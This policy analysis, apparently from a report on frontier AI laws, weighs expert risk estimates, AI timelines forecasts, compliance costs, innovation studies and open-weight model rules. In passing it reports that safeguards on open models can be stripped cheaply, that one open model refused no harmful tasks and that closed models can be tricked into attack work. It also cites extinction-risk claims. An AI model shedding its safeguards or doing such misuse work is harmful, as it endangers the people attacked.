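*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming estimates from a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others said. They considered 24 risks, including weapons, false information and unemployment. For 18 of these risks, they estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

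Taken together, those answers are hard to believe. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The risks are surely linked, which lowers the figure, and unemployment could cost $100 billion without a sudden disaster. Still, the answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply only about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. People probably give higher numbers when they judge dangers one at a time, because at least a few per cent seems reasonable for each.

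The Delphi study is more useful on whether precautions would help, a question that most surveys leave out. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5. Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. The experts therefore thought that precautions would reduce many of the risks, but the count doesn't show by how much, since a fall from 11% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 40% to 1%.

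Experts have less confidence that governments will keep up. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts agreed on little except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American directive against two Anthropic models came days after that panel's survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

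### Forecasts of when AI will automate research

Other forecasts are about how capable AI will be and when. The biggest recent change came on November 10, 2026, when the AI Futures Project, which had argued against treating "speculative risk" as a separate category, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

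The group had been moving slowly in this direction. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts as only slightly shorter than before. At that time Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

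The main reason for the November change was a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the fastest version of their model.

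This is a lot to base on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, so AI's contribution could be roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times. The group used several methods, but their results ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The group had earlier erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted, a figure later raised to 75%. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. It deserves credit for publishing its errors, but legislators should expect its forecast dates to change again.

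Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk because of their general record, since their record on AI is poor.

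The risk of an AI catastrophe depends both on whether very capable AI is built and on how likely it is to cause one. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The risk of catastrophe from such a system would be 16% if it had a 20% chance of causing one, but 0.8% if it had a 1% chance. Evidence about timing cannot show which is closer to the truth. Lifland and colleagues address the danger with a separate claim, that companies are not on track to align such a system. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked to assume very rapid progress, gave a 10% chance of a smaller catastrophe.

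Timelines matter more directly for deciding when to legislate. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a bill that takes as long as California took to get from SB 1047 to SB 53 would pass too late to influence how companies handle the change. If it happens in 2035, Congress would have time to run more tests first.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*, but that human extinction by AI has no such class. An estimate depends on whether AI is compared with earlier inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which suggests a much higher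 risk. No data can show which comparison is right.

Probabilities can also come from theory. Astronomers could estimate the odds of a collision with the asteroid YR4 without a record of past collisions, because they know the laws that govern its path. There is no settled theory of how a highly capable AI system will behave or how society will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement. People reasonably trust a weather forecaster whose predictions have come true hundreds of times, but nobody has a record of predicting events like human extinction. Even a long record may not help much when events are rare. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, while another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first is right, there is still a 37% chance that none happens, so the absence of disasters would not prove that forecaster wrong.

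The usual reply is that a government's decision on a law implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. By the break-even formula, a legislator who rejects a $500 million law that would remove a tenth of a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the yearly risk were below 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do not worry much about alien invasions, which also lack a reference class, accepted theory or track record. But governments ignore aliens because almost everyone judges an invasion to be extremely unlikely, which is itself a rough probability estimate, so the example supports the reply.

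The reply is correct, but it proves less than its supporters want. The legislator might have voted no because the law seemed unlikely to work or gave officials too much power, so the vote does not reveal a particular belief about the danger. Needing an estimate also does not make it accurate. The table converts some of the estimates into yearly risks, using the artificial assumption that the danger is the same every year.

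| Whose estimate | Event | Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction by AI | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |
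| Williams, 2026, without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction by AI | 70% in three years | 33% |

The highest estimate of extinction risk is more than 6,000 times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put one of these estimates into a cost-benefit analysis and treat the result as a finding.

Unreliable estimates can still be useful when the decision is not close. The panel's two figures for the annual risk of AI killing a tenth of humanity are 0.03% and 0.14%. Under either figure, a law that breaks even at a risk of 0.01% a year is worth passing and one that breaks even at 1% is not. The choice of figure matters only for laws that break even between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the true risk may lie outside this range, perhaps at zero. That is possible, but the same doubt applies to their own view that restricting access to AI could make the world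 more dangerous, which also has no reference class.

Track records on related questions are also more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities, but in the Active Site trial, virologists greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. A legislator might therefore trust experts somewhat more when they predict capabilities than when they predict the resulting harm. By 2031, there will also be some evidence on whether the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was right about smaller disasters, though not about extinction.

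### Opinion polls

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down. In a September 2026 survey by the polling company Verasight, 63% said to slow it down and 5% said to accelerate it. Many researchers agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

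The public was cautious before the September warnings. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Of those surveyed, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure. The questions were different, so the two results do not show that support fell from 67% to 63%.

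Polls also probably overstate how certain the public is that AI will destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought this outcome somewhat or very likely. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a number, their median estimate was only 35%, and that was for an event that might kill as few as 50 people. People who call extinction "somewhat likely" may be expressing unease more than estimating a probability. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

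A legislator can learn from such polls how much risk voters want to accept, which is partly a question of values. But in the 2025 question about a pause, pollsters told respondents that experts had proposed it and mentioned no drawbacks. They left out the two objections that opponents raise most often, that a pause might delay new medicines and that China might not pause. Some of the 67% would surely change their minds if they heard these objections, but the poll did not measure how many. A pollster could find out by adding a sentence about China for a random half of the sample and a sentence about delayed medicines for the other half, then comparing both groups' answers with those of people who saw the original question.

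## What economic studies say about the cost to innovation

A law aimed at AI catastrophe can slow innovation by using up the time and money of the companies it covers, discouraging other companies from growing large enough to be covered, or delaying useful products. No published study seems to have measured any of these effects for a frontier AI law. At the start of December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The best available evidence is cost estimates and studies of quite different rules.

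### What compliance costs the companies covered

California's official analysis of SB 53 estimated the law's cost to the state but not to companies. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, mostly on eight staff. The bill's sponsors told legislators that it required little compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily, but they also gave no figure for companies' costs.

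*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) uses several language models to estimate how much work the RAISE Act would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This method is weak, and Rinehart gave the models a June 2025 version of the bill that included outside audits, which legislators later removed. Still, even the highest estimate is less than a year and a half of work for one person.

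The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what it would cost to comply with a strict draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimates about €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07% of the estimated investment of nearly €2 billion needed to build such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the share is 1.34%.

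The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, called its own calculations back-of-the-envelope. Its percentages are low partly because it counted the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost as little as $100 million to train at cloud prices, and €1.4 million is about 1.6% of that (at $1.15 to the euro).

Opponents of regulation often quote much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These figures come from a debate about "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, which fall under a different part of the Act. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and the European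 Commission reached different totals because the think tank included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission left it out because most companies already had one. The 17% figure also cannot be applied to frontier models, because much of the cost is fixed. €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system, but 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion model.

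Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. As a rough example, suppose a company of this size releases four frontier models a year and spends the €1.4 million that the Future Society estimates for each, or about $6.5 million in all. Suppose it also needs 2,810 hours of work, Rinehart's highest figure, at a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour, which adds $1.4 million. The total is about $8 million a year, probably an overestimate because some of the work appears in both figures. The table compares this company with one that has just reached SB 53's revenue threshold and releases one model a year.

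| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Share if the cost is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's size, four models | $47 billion | $8 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| At SB 53's threshold, one model | $500 million | $3 million | 0.6% | 6% |

The cost of a disclosure law is trivial for the largest developers, even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but it could matter for the smallest companies with full duties under SB 53. The example also leaves out the cost of the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, which nobody can estimate because there is no established method for their main task.

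### French firms that stopped short of 50 workers

A law can also affect companies it does not yet cover. The best study of this effect is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. The three economists followed the patents of 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 workers at the start, between 1994 and 2007.

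Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with patents dropped among firms with just under 50 workers. To check whether the rules caused this drop, Aghion and colleagues looked at exporting manufacturers when foreign demand for their products rose. On average, a 10% bigger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 workers responded much less, apparently because growth would have pushed them over the threshold. The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results and estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

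If a company at SB 53's threshold had a profit margin of 20%, a cost of 0.6% of revenue would be 3% of its profit, slightly more than the French tax. The company would have a reason to delay crossing the threshold, just as a French firm with 49 workers does.

But the 5.7% figure does not apply to frontier AI. In the economists' model, the burden grows with profit, and most of the lost innovation comes from firms already above the threshold. A safety framework costs roughly the same to write whether a company earns $1 billion or $50 billion, so the burden becomes negligible relative to the company's size as it grows. An owner with 49 workers can also run a comfortable business for decades without hiring another, whereas an AI developer that stopped growing at $499 million would probably lose its investors. Aghion and colleagues also found that the rules reduced only incremental patents, because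 firms that expected to cross the threshold pursued innovations big enough to justify crossing it.

Few companies are near the thresholds now. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Such counts are uncertain because companies often keep their training compute secret. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI update from about a year earlier that counted 30 models above 10^25. It also cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that now trains a model with 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about a year and a half. More companies will therefore cross the compute threshold, although SB 53's revenue test would still exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

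### Apps that disappeared after a privacy law

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to measure the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. They estimated that the slower arrival of new apps would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by 32%, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

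Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also purging apps without a privacy policy. The number of apps began to drop sharply almost two months before the GDPR took effect, including a fall of 116,654 in a single day. Apple's store, which EU users also relied on, had no similar drop.

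This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It is weaker against the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. But that decline began in 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, as the economists think, or the app market may have been slowing for other reasons. The GDPR applied to apps worldwide if they had European users, so the economists had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison.

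The size of the effect is weak evidence about frontier laws. Millions of apps earned almost nothing, so a few hours of legal advice could make one of them unprofitable, but the same expense would not do that to a company large enough to have SB 53's full duties.

The study is more relevant to the complaint that vague laws frighten developers. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer said they had removed several small apps because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation."

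In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, similarly complained that the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to prevent "unreasonable" risks without knowing what counted as unreasonable or which safeguards were good enough. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York has since cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A law like SB 53 also gives companies less reason for this kind of fear, because it mostly holds them to plans they wrote themselves.

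Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This supports the critics, because it means the missing apps included many that would have been popular. If a badly drafted AI law discouraged start-ups, the public would likewise lose some of the best products along with the worst, without knowing which ones.

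### Rules that led to new inventions

Regulation sometimes encourages innovation. Aghion and colleagues review several examples. In one, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found more innovation where the law made it harder to fire employees. One explanation is that people put more effort into risky projects when their employer cannot dismiss them and keep the rewards. The business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that environmental rules can also encourage innovation.

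The overall evidence is mixed. Other economists cited in the same review found that a Spanish reform relaxing labour rules increased innovation, and that less regulated countries have larger high-tech sectors. One study of multinational companies found the reverse of the French pattern, with job protection reducing radical inventions but not affecting incremental ones. A legislator can conclude that the effect depends heavily on the rule, but not that catastrophe laws will produce enough new inventions to offset their costs.

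Rules can also change what people invent. In France, firms near the threshold shifted towards patents for labour-saving automation, which let them grow without hiring. A compute threshold gives AI developers a similar reason to build more capable models with less computing power. That would be technical progress, but it would also help dangerous models stay below the threshold. Companies may also automate compliance, which would be more welcome. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that they will have little choice, because AI systems change too quickly for human compliance teams to keep up.

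### The cost of delay

Delay could easily cost more than the paperwork. A company with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in about $900 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay costs the company about $90 million, more than ten times the yearly compliance bill in the example above. Customers also lose the use of the model during the delay.

By this measure, the bills differ much more than they do in the paperwork they require. SB 53 makes a developer publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, but sets no waiting period. The 21 days of National Security Agency access in Warner's July bill could cost the company in the example about $270 million per model if the model was otherwise ready, or nothing if the agency worked while the company ran its own tests. A 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cost about $580 million. These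 estimates assume that the sales are lost for good, although some customers would buy later.

The longest delays so far came from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, the export controls on Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's pauses in training after the Hugging Face hack, none of which was required by a catastrophe law.

Some companies have also held AI products back from Europe, and critics often blame "AI regulation" in general. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold several AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later, Meta said it would not release a new model there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was about using people's posts as training data, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Both cases show that European law can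 delay AI products, but neither can be attributed to rules against catastrophe.

### What companies have done since SB 53 took effect

If SB 53 were seriously damaging the companies it covers, the damage would probably show at Anthropic. In May 2026, five months after the law took effect, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document the company submitted in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, and commitments to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

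Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists its principal executive offices in San Francisco, so the company has not left California either. But this is weak evidence that it finds SB 53 only a light burden, because moving would not free it from every such law. Ebers points out that the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model available to New York residents, wherever the developer is based. Anthropic also favours regulation, so a company that opposed SB 53 might behave differently.

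These figures cannot rule out a small effect. If SB 53 had reduced Anthropic's fundraising by 1%, the company would have raised about $650 million less, and nobody could detect that during an investment boom. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's huge growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. It would be wrong to blame the law for that slowdown or to credit it with the $65 billion. An economist would need a comparison group, such as similar developers the law doesn't cover, but the frontier developers all sell to the same American customers. Start-ups that never formed because of the law would also not appear in any company's accounts.

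The companies' filings under SB 53 don't help much in estimating the cost of compliance either. The state's first summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will describe the incidents but not the hours companies spent reporting them.

### Whether fifty different laws would cost more

Companies often say they could accept one set of rules but not fifty. Rinehart's highest estimate of the compliance work under the RAISE Act after the first year was 1,600 hours a year, or $800,000 at $500 an hour. If all fifty states passed laws that each created this much separate work, the total would be $40 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $47 billion in revenue, but 8% for one with $500 million. Unrelated state laws would therefore hurt smaller developers most and could help protect the largest from competition.

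The existing frontier laws overlap considerably. A developer can write one safety framework for California, New York and Illinois, and if it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, it will also meet California's 15-day deadline. According to Cooley, New York also copied California's provision that lets developers report incidents to the federal government instead and send the state only a copy. The same work may also meet European requirements. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found companies' published frameworks largely matched the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice.

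The main extra duties are New York's ownership filings and Illinois's independent audits. The audits cost money because Illinois requires more scrutiny, and a national law with the same requirement would cost just as much. The patchwork of state laws itself adds only the expense of doing the same thing in different ways, which so far seems small.

The cost to innovation may grow. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. That test could cover companies that SB 53 does not. States have also passed many laws on other AI subjects. The combined burden of those laws may be considerable,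 but replacing the laws on catastrophic risk would do almost nothing to reduce it.

### What a serious accident could cost the industry

Supporters of catastrophe laws reply that an accident would slow innovation far more than a safety plan does. Nuclear power is an example. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident at the Fukushima plant in March 2011. All of them were offline by May 2012, and the country produced no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and the last ones in 2023, although none of them had suffered an accident.

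An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator and its regulators. Japan already had nuclear safety laws, so the case supports only regulation that works. The case is also extreme, because many people already feared nuclear power and governments could replace it with imported gas. The Hugging Face hack led to a lawsuit and new bills, but no government shut down the AI industry.

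The possible loss is still large compared with the cost of a light law. If an accident stopped a company with $47 billion in annual revenue from selling its models for a year, a law costing it $8 million a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a shutdown by about one in 6,000. If we count only lost profit, at a 20% margin, the law would have to lower the chance by about one in 1,200. It is unknown whether SB 53 lowers the chance by either amount.

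A company that takes every precaution can still lose its market because of a competitor's mistake, as the German reactor owners did. Voluntary safety measures cannot protect it from that, so even a profit-minded developer has a reason to want binding rules for its rivals.

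## What such laws mean for open-weight models

Safety duties are easiest to meet when a company runs its model on its own servers. It can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did when it locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people have downloaded. It does not know who has them, and a safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it. A company that publishes its weights may therefore be unable to comply with a duty to monitor or shut down its model.

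### SB 1047's shutdown duty and its rule on modified models

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and held them responsible for some models that other people had modified. Legislators rewrote both provisions several times in 2024.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | How much fine-tuning made someone else responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | The model and all copies and derivatives | No amount |
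| Early June | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, with an exemption for openly licensed models | A quarter of the original compute |
| June 20 | "A covered model", plus derivatives that the developer controlled | 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | Only copies that the developer controlled | 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |

Under the April text of the California bill, a shutdown meant stopping every copy of a model on any computer in the possession of "a person", which the bill defined as practically any individual or organisation. Taken literally, this required a developer to be able to switch off a model on a stranger's laptop. Brookings describes the versions before June 20 as unambiguously limited to models under the developer's control, but the April wording does not support that. A developer could avoid this duty by ruling out any hazardous capability,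 including those that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning.

According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the early June exemption covered models that people could use under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", meaning a licence open to everyone. A new definition soon replaced the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) said that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", but the new definition still listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. The August amendments added that detail.

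It was harder to decide how much retraining by others should end a developer's responsibility for a model. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains that the early June limit was a quarter of the original training compute, which developers would have to disclose so that others could calculate the limit. The later threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the compute of a model that had just reached 10^26. The committee's analysts doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across so much retraining. OpenAI had found that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

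The $10 million minimum protected people who make small changes to open models. But the California Legislature's enrolled text counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the definition excludes the cheap modifications that a criminal is most likely to make, although a court could still have found that the original model materially enabled the resulting harm.

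No amendment resolved the strongest part of the objection. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused a critical harm, and to account in its testing for people removing the safeguards. According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that kept a dangerous model's weights private could have complied by refusing requests and monitoring customers, but a company that published them probably could not. The bill would therefore have limited an open model's capabilities in dangerous fields more strictly than a closed model's.

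From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren's complaint that the bill applied "liability to downstream use". Her complaint was thus partly right even of the final version. But Brookings notes that the duty of care mattered only where it required more than ordinary negligence law already did.

### How later laws treat open weights

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes a shutdown duty or exempts open-weight models. An open-weight developer has to publish the same reports as a company that sells access, and it can do so before release. The incident rules suit open models less well, because a developer cannot see what happens when its model runs on other people's computers and may learn of a disaster through news reports.

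The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is close to SB 1047's ratio, and the California analysts' doubts apply to it too.

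The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification". So a company that first sold access to a frontier model and later released its weights would have to publish a new report with any assessment of the catastrophic risk. This rule is sensible because release removes safeguards that the first assessment may have relied on. The bill requires security only for weights that are not public.

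The bill's emergency power would be useful mainly before a model's weights are released. The commerce secretary could restrict particular "channels of access", and so could forbid a company to publish weights while letting it sell hosted access. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it.

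The FRONTIER Act is also unclear about people who modify models. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a hobbyist who slightly adjusts a downloaded frontier model might technically have trained one. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a minimum for spending on fine-tuning, like SB 1047's $10 million, would remove the doubt. A draft statute by Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. This is fairer to the original company but could give small modifiers duties they cannot meet.

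The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) avoids the problem SB 1047 had. Its shutdown duty applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company running someone else's open model could be covered, but it would only have to switch the model off on its own servers. Lieu acknowledges in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written does not reach open-weight models, and calls them "a difficult problem".

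### Working out the marginal risk

Whether legislators should restrict open models depends on how much danger those models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way of working this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Slightly simplified, their method is:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
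3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Ask how easily society could adapt.

An analyst should also state any assumptions, since most of these steps involve some guesswork.

One possible threat is a criminal who exploits a web browser flaw after the browser's makers have published a fix but before users have received it. This risk is older than AI, because a skilled programmer can find the flaw by studying the fix. Existing defences include automatic updates and features that limit what a hijacked browser can do.

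Some evidence now supports the fourth step. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned unshipped security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. This cost roughly $1,000 each time, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The marginal risk also depends on what the same work would cost without an open model. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000. The model would then make the attack 20 times cheaper and make it available to people who don't know such an expert. But if criminals can already trick a closed model into doing the same work for $1,500, the open model adds little risk.

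Browser makers could adapt fairly easily by shipping fixes faster or delaying publication of the code. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can update quickly would find adapting much harder. The marginal risk of the same model can therefore be small for one target and large for another, and a single figure for "the risk of open weights" would not show the difference.

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The nonprofit SaferAI has since tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, and found it only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the harmful tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The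 lack of refusals shows that one defence is missing, but not how much more damage people could do as a result. In biology, the Active Site trial found little benefit to beginners even from leading closed models with their filters off.

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Almost every new release adds little risk compared with the open models already available. But if ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10%, the total would be about 2.6 times the original risk, although no single release looked important. Both SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act guard against this. They excuse a developer when dangerous information is available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of the kind the exclusion names. Under SB 1047, a developer could still have argued that its release made no difference. The sponsors expected judges to ask whether the criminal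 could have caused the harm anyway, according to their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

### How far open models are behind

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated on December 3, 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

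The gap used to be wider. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same benchmark index as Raschka, puts it at almost ten months in December 2024. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but on long attacks against simulated networks it matched only one from the previous November. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so Epoch's later, slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap has grown again.

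These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months when the questions were public but 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. The comparisons also leave out the unreleased models that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about.

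### Containment or preparation

One conclusion is that a single country cannot contain a capability for long. By Raschka's figures, a law stopping American companies from publishing weights would not delay criminals, because they could already download a Chinese model about three months ahead of the best American one. By August, officials and AI company leaders in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The government could keep these models out of many American products, but not off the computers of attackers abroad. An agreement with China might achieve more, if both governments enforced it.

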